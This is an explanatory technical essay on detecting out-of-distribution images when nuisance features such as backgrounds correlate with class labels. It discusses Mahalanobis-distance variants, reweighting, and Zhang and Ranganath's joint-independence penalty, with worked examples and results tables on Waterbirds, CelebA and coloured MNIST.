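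Zhang and Ranganath attribute the harm from nuisance information to estimation error. They argue that if the representation contains all the semantic information needed to separate outliers from ID inputs, a detector with a perfect estimate of the ID density would succeed even when the representation also contains nuisance information.

An exact density estimate is enough to detect outliers if ID inputs and outliers never have the same representation. The ID density is then zero at every outlier and positive at every ID input, so a threshold just above zero separates them. Adding background features cannot change this. If the two distributions overlap, however, a detector can fail even with an exact density estimate.

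Suppose the representation has d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for ID inputs. Outliers have the same distribution except that one feature has mean 3. The other d − 1 features might describe the background. The detector knows the true mean and covariance, so its squared distance is the sum of the squared features.

For ID inputs, this sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The shifted feature raises the mean to d + 9 for outliers and the standard deviation to √(2d + 36). If we treat both sums as normally distributed, then

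AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4d + 36))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Features d | Squared distance, ID inputs (mean ± s.d.) | Squared distance, outliers (mean ± s.d.) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 19 ± 7.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 100 ± 14.1 | 109 ± 15.4 | 67% |
| 512 | 512 ± 32.0 | 521 ± 32.6 | 58% |

The outlier's extra distance is always 9, but the random variation in the other features grows as their number increases. With 100 features, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 84% of outliers. A detector that used only the shifted feature would have an AUROC of about 98% regardless of the number of features.

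Detection is poor in this example even though the features contain the semantic information and the density is exact. The ID density describes only how ID inputs vary, not which of the 100 features will change when an unfamiliar object appears. Zhang and Ranganath refer to semantic dimensions on which ID inputs and outliers do not overlap, so the example limits their claim without contradicting it. It also shows that more training data or a better density model would not always solve the problem.

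The example also illustrates their related point that outliers are easier to detect when they differ from ID inputs on more dimensions. If the outliers were shifted by 3 in ten of the 100 features, their squared distance would rise by 90 and the AUROC would be about 99.9%. Zhang and Ranganath therefore try to remove nuisance information during training, so that more of the representation describes the object.

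Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, ran a similar simulation with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature differed between groups, with a mean of −1 in one ID class, +1 in the other, and −3 or +3 in the outliers. The outliers were eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance, but the AUROC was only 83.13%. Replacing the 9 and 36 in the formula above with 64 and 256 gives nearly the same value, 83%. Dilution therefore causes most of the failure in this simulation, even though the detector estimated its means and covariance from data.

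### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds compared

Ming and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix scores on the same three tasks as the output-based scores. The table compares these two scores with maximum softmax probability (MSP), and its novel-nuisance column averages three outlier sets. The correlation strength ρ is 0.9 for coloured MNIST, 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

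| Dataset | Score | FPR95, shared-nuisance | FPR95, novel-nuisance | AUROC, shared-nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | MSP | 42.99 | 3.15 | 77.75 |
| Coloured MNIST | Mahalanobis | 14.97 | 0.04 | 88.65 |
| Coloured MNIST | Gram matrix | 4.33 | 0.05 | 96.89 |
| Waterbirds | MSP | 74.68 | 47.53 | 79.22 |
| Waterbirds | Mahalanobis | 69.35 | 0.80 | 82.73 |
| Waterbirds | Gram matrix | 58.25 | 0.65 | 87.33 |
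| CelebA | MSP | 83.70 | 22.60 | 68.22 |
| CelebA | Mahalanobis | 78.75 | 2.33 | 83.12 |
| CelebA | Gram matrix | 81.21 | 3.11 | 68.58 |

On Waterbirds, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score almost eliminates missed novel-nuisance outliers, lowering FPR95 from 47.53% to 0.80%. For shared-nuisance outliers, FPR95 falls by only 5 points, to 69.35%, and even that gain may be due to chance. FPR95 for the energy score had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs on the same task, and if the Mahalanobis score varies as much, a 5-point difference could easily arise from run-to-run variation.

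The Gaussian example suggests why the two kinds of outlier behave differently. House numbers differ from bird photographs in colour, texture and layout, so they probably change many features. Even a shift of 1 in each of 100 features would add 100 to the squared distance and give an AUROC above 99.9%. A photograph of an empty lake may change only the features that respond to birds, and random variation in the other features can hide that change.

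Ming and colleagues conclude that feature-based scores generally improve detection, and that the Mahalanobis score improves it most on shared-nuisance outliers. In their results, however, the Gram-matrix score brings a larger gain on both coloured MNIST and Waterbirds. On CelebA, the Gram-matrix score is hardly better than MSP, and the energy score has a lower FPR95 (71.28%) than either feature-based score. Both feature-based scores clearly beat all three output-based scores only on coloured MNIST.

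In a two-dimensional plot of the CelebA representations, the two hair-colour classes form separate clusters. The bald men lie between these clusters and partly overlap them, while house numbers lie well apart. Men and women are thoroughly mixed within each cluster, but the representation can still encode gender in directions that the plot does not show. In Zhang and Ranganath's CelebA networks, which learned to separate blond from non-blond hair, decision trees could still predict gender well from the full representation.

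### One layer or all layers

Zhang and Ranganath computed the Mahalanobis score from the penultimate layer alone. Its AUROC for shared-nuisance outliers was poor and changed little between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, while the AUROC of output-based scores declined. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score could do worse than output-based scores even when the correlation was strong.

The same networks and score did very well on novel-nuisance outliers. At ρ = 0.9, the AUROC was 99.01% for house numbers on Waterbirds, 99.81% for house numbers on CelebA, and 99.86% for blue digits. MSP reached 91.52%, 94.14% and 85.01% on these tests, respectively.

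Nuisance information is present at every correlation strength, which is consistent with the stable results but does not guarantee them. Suppose one feature is +1 for every water scene and −1 for every land scene. At ρ = 0.5, its mean among waterbirds is 0 and its variance is 1, so either background adds 1 to the squared distance from the waterbird mean. At ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.36, so water adds only 0.11 but land adds 9, as much as the unfamiliar object in the earlier example. Waterbirds on land would then resemble outliers, and detection would get worse as ρ rose.

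Variation within each type of scene would weaken this effect, because the average difference between water and land matters less when lakes look different from oceans and bamboo forests look different from broadleaf forests. This might explain the stable results, although Zhang and Ranganath do not test it.

Besides the different CelebA classes and the Waterbirds seed, they give one more reason why their numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues, who combined features from all layers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) gives the formula for the combined score:

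S(x) = Σₗ αₗ · (−minₖ Mₖ,ₗ(x))

Here Mₖ,ₗ is the squared distance to class k in layer l, and αₗ is the weight of that layer. Finding the best weights requires a validation set of outliers, which can bias the detector toward the kind of outlier in that set.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) shows both the benefit and the risk of combining layers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, combining layers raised the AUROC for house numbers from 93.92% to 98.37%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the layer weights and a small input perturbation on one set of outliers, then tested the detector on others. After tuning on house numbers, the AUROC was 98.4% for house numbers but only 58.4% for TinyImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, and 43.4% for LSUN scenes. When they tuned on TinyImageNet or LSUN instead,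 the AUROC for that same dataset was 98.2%.

The choice of layers could therefore account for a large difference between papers. It has not been established that this choice explains the shared-nuisance results, because Kamoi and Kobayashi used conventional outliers and Zhang and Ranganath did not test the all-layer version. Tuning also has a practical problem, since a factory that could collect representative outliers in advance would already know much of what the detector is meant to find.

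### Discounting directions common to all classes

If irrelevant features dilute the distance, an obvious response is to leave them out. Kamoi and Kobayashi do this with a *partial Mahalanobis distance*. They write the squared distance as a sum over the principal components, the directions uⱼ in which the features vary independently of one another, and keep only a subset J:

M_J(x) = Σ_{j∈J} (uⱼᵀ(r(x) − μ))² / λⱼ

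The eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the training data along uⱼ, and μ is the mean of the nearest class. When J contains every component, the formula gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

They tested it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. The nine components with the largest variance gave an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly more than all 512 together (93.92%). By contrast, a simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with nine high-variance components but only 20.5% with the other 503. (For the classifier, they computed the components without subtracting the class means.) Most of the information that exposed the outliers was therefore not needed for classification.

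A *marginal Mahalanobis distance*, which ignores the classes and fits one normal distribution to all the training data, also reached 93.92%.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern for near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, distances differed clearly between the two sets only along the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions gave similar distances for both sets, which made the total distance worse at separating them. A partial distance worked best with the top 76 directions, reaching an AUROC of 79.72%, while the AUROC of the marginal distance fell to 52.88%.

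The best directions to keep therefore depend on the outliers. A direction's variance also does not indicate whether it describes the object or the background. In the Gaussian example, every feature has variance 1, so ranking features by variance would not identify the one that matters.

To avoid choosing a subset, Ren and colleagues propose a *relative Mahalanobis distance*:

Rₖ(x) = Mₖ(x) − M₀(x)

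S(x) = −minₖ Rₖ(x)

M₀ is the marginal distance, computed from the overall mean μ₀ and the overall covariance C₀. A feature with the same distribution in every class contributes about equally to Mₖ and M₀, so subtracting M₀ from Mₖ removes its contribution. This raised the AUROC from 83.13% to 100% in a simulation with 1,024 features, and from 74.98% to 81.08% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The benefit of the relative distance depends on whether the network was trained further on the ID classes. With pretrained networks that Ren and colleagues did not train further, the relative distance beat the ordinary one by 3 to 17 points. After further training, the two were close on most benchmarks. Ren and colleagues suspect that this training removes most features that do not distinguish the classes. However, Zhang and Ranganath's bird networks, which were also pretrained and then trained further,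 still encoded the background. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also finds the ordinary distance weak on near outliers and describes the relative distance as designed for them.

Shared-nuisance outliers pose a different problem, which follows from the definition of the overall covariance:

C₀ = C + B

B is the covariance of the class means around μ₀. With two classes, B has only one direction, along the line between the two means. The rest of the calculation is the same for Mₖ and M₀, so it cancels. What remains depends on the representation through a single number:

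t(x) = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ C⁻¹ r(x)

Up to a constant, t(x) is the log-odds of class 1 against class 2 under the fitted normal distributions, so the relative distance makes a feature-based detector behave much like an output-based one. The two differ mainly on inputs far beyond the class means, such as the outliers in Ren and colleagues' simulation, which the relative distance flags despite their extreme log-odds. With K classes, the relative distance depends on at most K − 1 such numbers.

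The subtraction can remove the evidence that a detector needs. Waterbirds and landbirds both have beaks and feathers, so a feature that responds to any bird is common to both classes. The absence of a bird would change this feature strongly, but the relative distance would cancel the change. But if ρ is 0.9, water is much more common in one class than in the other, so the subtraction does not remove the background.

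The same algebra limits *MahaVar* (2026), which supplements the smallest distance with information about how the distances vary across classes. With two classes, the variance of the distances depends only on M₁ − M₂, which is again a function of the log-odds.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested the relative distance on shared-nuisance outliers. They used a ResNet-50 without retraining its features for each task, and the highest correlation available in each dataset. UrbanCars contains city and country cars, and both the background and a second object are correlated with the class. Its outliers show these two cues without a car. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

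| ID data | Classes | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 90.2 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| CelebA | 2 | 57.8 | 33.6 | 46.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 91.8 | 47.4 | 38.5 |
| Animals in eight settings | 24 | 62.9 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet classes with misleading cues | 100 | 58.4 | 68.8 | 83.1 |

In all three two-class tasks, the relative distance performs much worse than the ordinary one and closer to MSP, as expected from the algebra. On CelebA, it gives bald men better scores than ID inputs about two-thirds of the time. With 24 or 100 classes, many more directions remain after the subtraction, and the relative distance performs better than the ordinary one.

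These datasets differ in their outliers as well as in their number of classes. The outliers in the two-class tasks lack the object or hair, whereas the animal outliers are other animals. Features that distinguish one known animal from another may also help to recognise a new one, which would favour the relative distance. The ImageNet result suggests this is not the whole explanation, since its outliers also lack the class object and the relative distance still gains 10 points.

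## Reweighting the training data and removing nuisance information

Instead of correcting the distance after training, Zhang and Ranganath change how the classifier learns. Their method, *nuisance-aware OOD detection*, requires a nuisance value for every training image, such as "water" or "land". The detection scores stay the same, but the training loss depends on which kind of score will be used:

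Output-based detector: reweighted classification loss

Feature-based detector: reweighted classification loss + λ · I(z; r(x), y)

I(z; r(x), y) is the mutual information between the nuisance z and the pair of the representation r(x) and the label y. It measures how much knowing the pair reduces uncertainty about the nuisance, and is zero only if the pair and the nuisance are independent. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

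### Weights that break the correlation

Each training example gets the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

The training distribution is p(x | y, z) p(y | z) p(z). Multiplying it by w replaces p(y | z) with p(y):

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p(y) p(z)

Label and nuisance are independent under this new distribution p⊥, while the appearance of a given bird on a given background stays the same. If the nuisance takes only a few values, counting the images in each group gives the weights. For 1,000 photographs with balanced classes and backgrounds at ρ = 0.9, they are:

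| Group | Images | p(y given z) | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |

In the toy classifier with an object cue and a background cue, reweighting sets the background weight b to zero. The boat's score falls from 2.20 to 0, and every bird scores 2.00.

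Reweighting has a drawback with real data that the toy model leaves out. The 50 waterbirds on land now count as much in total as the 450 on water, so the peculiarities of a few images have a large influence. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here equals 4ρ(1−ρ) times the number of images. It is 84% of the data at ρ = 0.7, 36% at ρ = 0.9 and 19% at ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 1 the method fails because no weight can make up for a group with no images.

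The weights also have little effect on a network that fits every training image perfectly, because its loss is close to zero under any weighting, so it matters when training stops. Zhang and Ranganath apply the weights to the validation loss too, and keep the version of the network with the lowest weighted loss. On Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds, their weights also balance the classes.

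Undersampling is a simpler alternative that discards majority images until all groups are the same size. At ρ = 0.9, it would keep only 200 of the 1,000 photographs. Zhang and Ranganath found that, on Waterbirds at this correlation strength, undersampling did about as well as reweighting for output-based detection but gave worse feature-based detection and lower classification accuracy.

### Where the two steps come from

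Both steps come from *nuisance-randomised distillation* (NuRD), a classification algorithm introduced in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. The first step makes the label and nuisance independent, either with the weights above or with a generative model that produces new images from random pairs of label and nuisance. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real photographs.

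NuRD guarantees that the reweighted classifier predicts at least as well as the class frequencies alone, however the link between nuisance and label changes. This guarantee holds if, under p⊥, the nuisance adds no information about the label once the classifier's representation is known. The whole image meets this condition when the background is visible in it, as it normally is in a photograph of a bird.

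This guarantee applies to log-likelihood on known classes and does not cover outliers. Zhang and Ranganath connect it to detection by arguing that a classifier that performs well however background and label are related cannot depend on the background alone. It is then less likely to assign a boat a high logit merely because the boat is on water.

NuRD's second step, *distillation*, deals with features that mix the label y with the nuisance z. Suppose one feature is y + z and another is y − z, each with some noise. Either feature helps to predict y even when y and z are independent, but its relation to y changes when the relation between y and z changes. The sum of the two features is 2y plus noise, which doesn't depend on z. On artificial data of this kind, with the relation between y and z reversed at test time, NuRD reached 58% accuracy and ordinary training (ERM) reached 39%. The best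 linear representation, which is this sum, gives 62%.

Distillation initially required only that the nuisance add nothing to the representation's prediction of the label. Training can then get stuck on representations that describe only the background, because they meet this requirement without predicting the label. NuRD therefore also requires the representation to be independent of the nuisance. Under p⊥, the two requirements are equivalent to *joint independence*, meaning that the nuisance is independent of the representation and label together. Zhang and Ranganath use the same condition for a different purpose, to leave the detector fewer background features to model.

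### Estimating the penalty with a critic

The mutual information in the penalty has no simple formula for a neural network, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates it. If the nuisance has only a few values, the critic receives r(x) and y and predicts z. The penalty is then the average, over the reweighted data, of

log [ p⊥(z | r(x), y) / p⊥(z) ]

If a critic cannot tell two equally common backgrounds apart, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If it gives one background a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The penalty reaches its maximum of ln 2 = 0.69 when the critic always gives the correct background a probability of 1.

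Training for a feature-based detector then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a weight for each training image.
2. Train the critic for two epochs on the reweighted data.
3. Update the classifier by one gradient step that lowers the reweighted classification loss plus λ times the estimated penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the network with the best reweighted validation loss.
5. Compute the feature-based score from this network in the usual way.

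Step 2 makes the method slow to train. If one epoch of classifier training has 50 gradient steps, 30 epochs require 3,000 passes of the critic over the training data. Zhang and Ranganath report training times from several minutes to several days, depending on the experiment. Detection is no slower, because the finished detector does not use the critic.

An imperfect critic tends to underestimate the mutual information, because any error in its probabilities lowers the average log-ratio on new data. The penalty can therefore approach zero while the representation still contains background information that a better critic would detect. A critic that overfits by memorising the training images can instead overestimate the mutual information. To prevent overfitting on Waterbirds, NuRD restarts the critic from scratch after every classifier step.

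A critic of this form is impractical if the nuisance is itself an image, such as a strip of background, because it would have to model a probability distribution over all possible strips. The *density-ratio* variant only has to distinguish real combinations of representation, label and strip from shuffled ones. All three come from the same photograph in a real combination, while a shuffled one takes its strip from another photograph chosen at random.

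Let d be the critic's probability that a combination is real. If it sees equal numbers of real and shuffled combinations and its probabilities are accurate, then

d / (1 − d) = p⊥(r(x), y, z) / [ p⊥(r(x), y) p⊥(z) ]

The average of log[d/(1 − d)] over the real combinations is the mutual information. If the representation contains no information about the background, real and shuffled combinations look alike, d is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. If the representation of a duck on a lake encodes the lake, the critic can classify its combination with a strip of bamboo forest as shuffled. It might then give the real combination d = 0.8, which contributes ln 4 = 1.39 to the average.

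### Why independence requires the reweighted data

If the penalty used the original training data, it would also remove information about the bird. Take a feature whose average is m₁ for waterbirds and m₂ for landbirds, and which does not respond to the background at all. At ρ = 0.9, with balanced classes and backgrounds, its averages over the two kinds of scene are

water: 0.9·m₁ + 0.1·m₂

land: 0.1·m₁ + 0.9·m₂

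A feature that is independent of the background must have the same average on both backgrounds. For a feature that responds only to the bird, this is possible only if m₁ = m₂, meaning that its average is the same for both classes. A feature that identified the class perfectly would get a penalty of 0.37, as in the example above, even though it contains no background information beyond what the class implies.

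After reweighting, both averages are 0.5·m₁ + 0.5·m₂ for any m₁ and m₂, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the classification loss on such features.

### A representation that passes the weaker test

It might seem enough to require that the representation be independent of the nuisance, without considering the label. Zhang and Ranganath give a counterexample. The object is a number y and the nuisance is a number z. For ID inputs, both are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. Outliers have the same nuisance values, but their y is uniform between −1 and 0. The network must summarise both numbers in one, and it computes

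r = y + z if y + z ≤ 1, and r = y + z − 1 otherwise

For ID inputs, the representation r is (y + z) mod 1. Since y is uniform between 0 and 1, adding z only rotates its values around that interval, and r is uniform for every value of z. Therefore r gives no information about z, and the representation passes the independence test.

It nevertheless confuses outliers with ID inputs:

| Input | y | z | y + z | r |
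|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| ID | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outlier | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Among the outliers, r has a triangular distribution between −1 and 1 with its peak at 0. A detector that knows the exact ID density can flag the half with negative r. The other half fall where the ID density is constant, so the detector cannot separate them from ID inputs, and its AUROC is 75%. The representation r = y would give 100%. If the network also wrapped negative sums around, as a full modulo operation does, the outliers would be uniform between 0 and 1 like the ID inputs, and detection would be no better than chance.

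A critic that receives the label y as well as r can recover the nuisance z exactly. For example, if y = 0.7, then r = 0.3 implies z = 0.6 and r = 0.8 implies z = 0.1. This representation therefore violates joint independence. Zhang and Ranganath also found that marginal independence performed worse than joint independence on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9.

In this example, the label describes the object completely, whereas "waterbird" covers many shapes and poses. Suppose instead that y is only the class, and that a number s, uniform between 0 and 1 in both classes, describes each bird's shape. A representation containing the class and (s + z) mod 1 satisfies joint independence, because s hides the nuisance just as y did before. Outliers with s between −1 and 0 could again overlap with ID inputs in this representation. Joint independence therefore prevents the network from mixing the background with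 the class, but not from mixing it with variation within a class.

Joint independence also does not ensure that the representation contains the information needed to detect outliers, since even a constant representation satisfies it. Only the classification loss keeps object information in the features, and that loss rewards information that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, not birds from boats.

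### Detection of shared-nuisance outliers

Zhang and Ranganath tested the method on coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA at ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, with λ = 1 for the penalty. They used a four-layer convolutional network for the digits and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for the other two. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

Reweighting substantially improved the detection of shared-nuisance outliers by maximum softmax probability (MSP). The maximum logit and ODIN scores followed the same pattern. Reweighting also raised the AUROC of the energy score on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, from 82.1% to 86.9%, but did not improve the energy score on coloured MNIST. Zhang and Ranganath infer that, on coloured MNIST, reweighting separated the largest logits of ID inputs and outliers, but not the sum over all logits that the energy score uses.

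The evidence for the penalty is less consistent, with clear gains in three of six settings. Reweighting with joint independence produced a statistically significant improvement in the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds at both correlation strengths and on CelebA at ρ = 0.7. On CelebA at ρ = 0.9, the results varied too much between seeds to show a clear gain, and on coloured MNIST the score did not improve. The pattern on Waterbirds also held when Zhang and Ranganath generated the dataset with three more seeds.

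The gains depended on matching the training method to the score. Reweighting alone did not consistently improve detection with the Mahalanobis score, and adding the penalty did not consistently improve detection with MSP. Running both kinds of detector would therefore require a separate classifier for each.

### What happens to novel-nuisance outliers

Zhang and Ranganath also tested the new networks on their novel-nuisance outliers, the blue digits and house numbers, because a method that helps with boats on water would be less useful if it made the detector miss these. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "RW" stands for reweighting and "RW + JI" for reweighting with joint independence.

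| Dataset | ρ | MSP, ERM | MSP, RW | MSP, RW + JI | Mahalanobis, ERM | Mahalanobis, RW | Mahalanobis, RW + JI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 73.6 | 96.4 | 94.3 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 65.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 85.0 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 92.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
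| CelebA | 0.7 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 86.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

For MSP, reweighting alone improves detection greatly on the coloured digits and moderately on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, with little change elsewhere. The toy classifier suggests that this is because reweighting raises the low scores that minority birds get when the correlation is strong. For the Mahalanobis score, reweighting alone changes the AUROC by at most 1.2 points.

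Adding the joint independence penalty gives the Mahalanobis score perfect detection on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it harms MSP on the same networks. The worst case is Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, where the AUROC falls from 91.5% with ERM to 69.8%. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that the penalty makes optimisation harder and produces a poor predictor. Classification accuracy only partly supports this explanation, since at ρ = 0.9 the network with the penalty classified 90.0% of a balanced test set correctly, only slightly below the 90.9% with reweighting alone.

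The house numbers might also be far from the birds in a direction that makes the classifier confident, since an input far outside the training data can have a very large gap between its two logits. The Mahalanobis score would then flag the house number for its distance, while its MSP would be high, as it is for a very clear example of one class. Zhang and Ranganath do not examine this possibility.

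### Why coloured MNIST is an exception

On coloured MNIST at ρ = 0.7, adding the penalty to reweighting lowers the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for blue digits from 98.5% to 65.0% (±21.7 points across seeds). Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure to the dataset's label noise, which puts both zeros and ones in each class. If the representation describes only the digit, each class forms two clusters, but the Mahalanobis score fits one normal distribution to each class, centred between the two clusters.

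An example with one made-up feature shows how serious this can be. The feature is −1 for a zero and +1 for a one. The first class is 75% zeros and the second is 75% ones, so their means are −0.5 and +0.5. Every ID digit is 0.5 away from the nearest mean. An unfamiliar digit with a feature value of 0 is also 0.5 away, so it gets the same score as the ID digits, and an unfamiliar digit at −0.5 would get a better score than any of them.

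Colour information can reduce this problem by letting the network place more examples of a class in one cluster. This draws the class mean towards that cluster and gives most ID digits a higher density. Removing the colour takes away this benefit. Zhang and Ranganath expect no such harm when the object determines the label, as it does on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Their explanation is about the Mahalanobis score's assumption that each class forms one cluster, not about feature-based detection in general. In the made-up example, a nearest-neighbour score would give every ID digit a distance of 0 and the unfamiliar digit, which is located at 0, a distance of 1. The assumption could also matter without label noise if a class contains several distinct types, such as ducks and albatrosses among the waterbirds.

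### How much nuisance information remains

To check whether the penalty worked, Zhang and Ranganath repeated the decision-tree test on the new networks. The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) for predicting the nuisance, with the ERM values for comparison.

| Dataset | ρ | ERM | Reweighting | Reweighting + joint independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 95.9 |
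| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 74.5 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 67.2 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 72.1 |

Reweighting alone barely changes the features in this respect, which fits the finding that it does not reliably help the Mahalanobis score.

The penalty removes a lot of background information, but far from all of it. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would further improve feature-based detection. They do not report results for a larger λ, which would be the obvious way to try this.

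Results with NuRD suggest that a larger λ is risky. When *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* raised λ from 1 to 5 on Waterbirds, some runs ended with close to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, or with a large remaining penalty. Even excluding runs with a large validation loss, average accuracy was 76%, compared with 83% at λ = 1. The paper recommends the largest λ at which training is stable across seeds, and suggests changing λ gradually during training.

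### Using the image border as the nuisance

Nuisance-aware detection requires someone to identify the nuisance in advance, which Zhang and Ranganath list as its first limitation. Any method that aims to be robust needs some such knowledge. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that inputs and labels from one training distribution are not enough. For any learning algorithm, they construct a family of distributions in which a robust classifier reaches 90% accuracy on every member, but the algorithm does no better than 50% on at least one.

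The proof uses two families that have one distribution in common. A classifier that beats chance throughout one family must do worse than chance somewhere in the other. If the training data come from the shared distribution, we cannot tell from them which family is the right one. In the bird example, we cannot tell from the photographs alone whether shape or scenery will stay linked to the label.

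If the object is usually in the centre of the photograph, the outer border can represent the background, so the photographs don't need background labels. In NuRD's Waterbirds experiment, the nuisance z was everything outside the central 196 × 196 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, a border 14 pixels wide that makes up about 23% of the image. On a test set with the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds reversed, NuRD reached 83% accuracy and ERM 66%. With a border twice as wide, NuRD reached 81%.

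Cropping the border away does not help. ERM on the central part of the images reached only 65%, because there is still background around the bird. The border is useful because it indicates what the rest of the background looks like. If the border shows a lake, the pixels around the bird probably do too, so weights based on the border also reduce the correlation in the centre.

When the nuisance is a strip of border pixels, p(y | z) can't be estimated by counting the examples in each group, because almost every strip is unique. Instead, a separate network estimates it by predicting the bird's class from the strip. If this network memorises its training images, it gives every correct label a probability of 1. Every weight then equals p(y), so reweighting has no effect when the classes are balanced. NuRD avoids this by *cross-fitting*, which means dividing the data into five parts and computing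 the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four.

The estimated probabilities must also be accurate, particularly when they are small. If a minority bird has a true p(y | z) of 0.1 but the network estimates 0.02, its weight is 25 instead of 5.

Puli and colleagues treat the border as one example of a *semantic corruption*, a change to the image that destroys information about the object but leaves the nuisance intact. A model can then predict the label from the corrupted image only by using the nuisance. Besides masking the centre, they cut images into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys a bird's shape but preserves the texture of water or leaves. They used each corrupted image in place of z to compute the weights and then trained on the reweighted data.

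On Waterbirds with the reversed pairing, masking the centre and shuffling patches both gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 87.2% using known background labels and 68.0% for ERM. The gap between masking and using known labels was larger for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the hospital was the nuisance. Masking reached 78.7%, using known hospital labels 81.7%, and ERM 65.3%. These experiments measured classification of known classes, not detection of new ones.

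On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath found similar detection results using the image border and using exact background labels, at both correlation strengths and for both MSP and the Mahalanobis score. Waterbirds is a favourable case for the border, however, because each bird was pasted onto a scene that usually extends to the edge of the image.

A border is a poor substitute when it contains the object or misses the nuisance. In a CelebA portrait, where hair colour is the class and gender is the nuisance, hair may reach the edge of the picture while most of the face is in the centre. Masking the centre could then leave the hair visible and hide much of the evidence for gender. The network that computes the weights would predict hair colour from the hair itself. Puli and colleagues warn that leftover object information can lead the final classifier to ignore useful features of the object.

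Shuffled patches have the opposite weakness. They preserve textures but break up any nuisance that is itself an object, such as a dog that often appears beside the cows. If a corruption destroys the nuisance along with the object, the corrupted image no longer predicts the label. With balanced classes, the weights then become equal and the method reduces to ordinary training. Puli and colleagues choose the type and size of corruption by its performance on validation data, which they weighted in the NuRD experiments to make the nuisance and label independent.

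## Whether robustness to spurious correlations is enough

Reweighting is meant to make a classifier robust, and Zhang and Ranganath's title states that such robustness improves the detection of new classes. For output-based detectors, their argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier that predicts well under every relationship between nuisance and label cannot rely on the nuisance alone.
2. A familiar background therefore no longer makes the classifier confident.
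3. Outliers with familiar backgrounds therefore get less confident outputs than ID inputs, so the detector can flag them.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude only that a robust classifier is "more likely to succeed" at detection. They are right to be cautious, because neither inference follows from robustness alone.

### Partial reliance on the background

If a classifier's output depended only on the background, reversing the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds would make it wrong about most birds. Good performance under every pairing therefore rules out complete reliance on the background, but not partial reliance, which can still harm detection.

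For example, the toy classifier with object weight a = 2 and background weight b = 1.5 labels every bird correctly, but it gives minority birds a score of only 0.5 and boats on water a score of 1.5.

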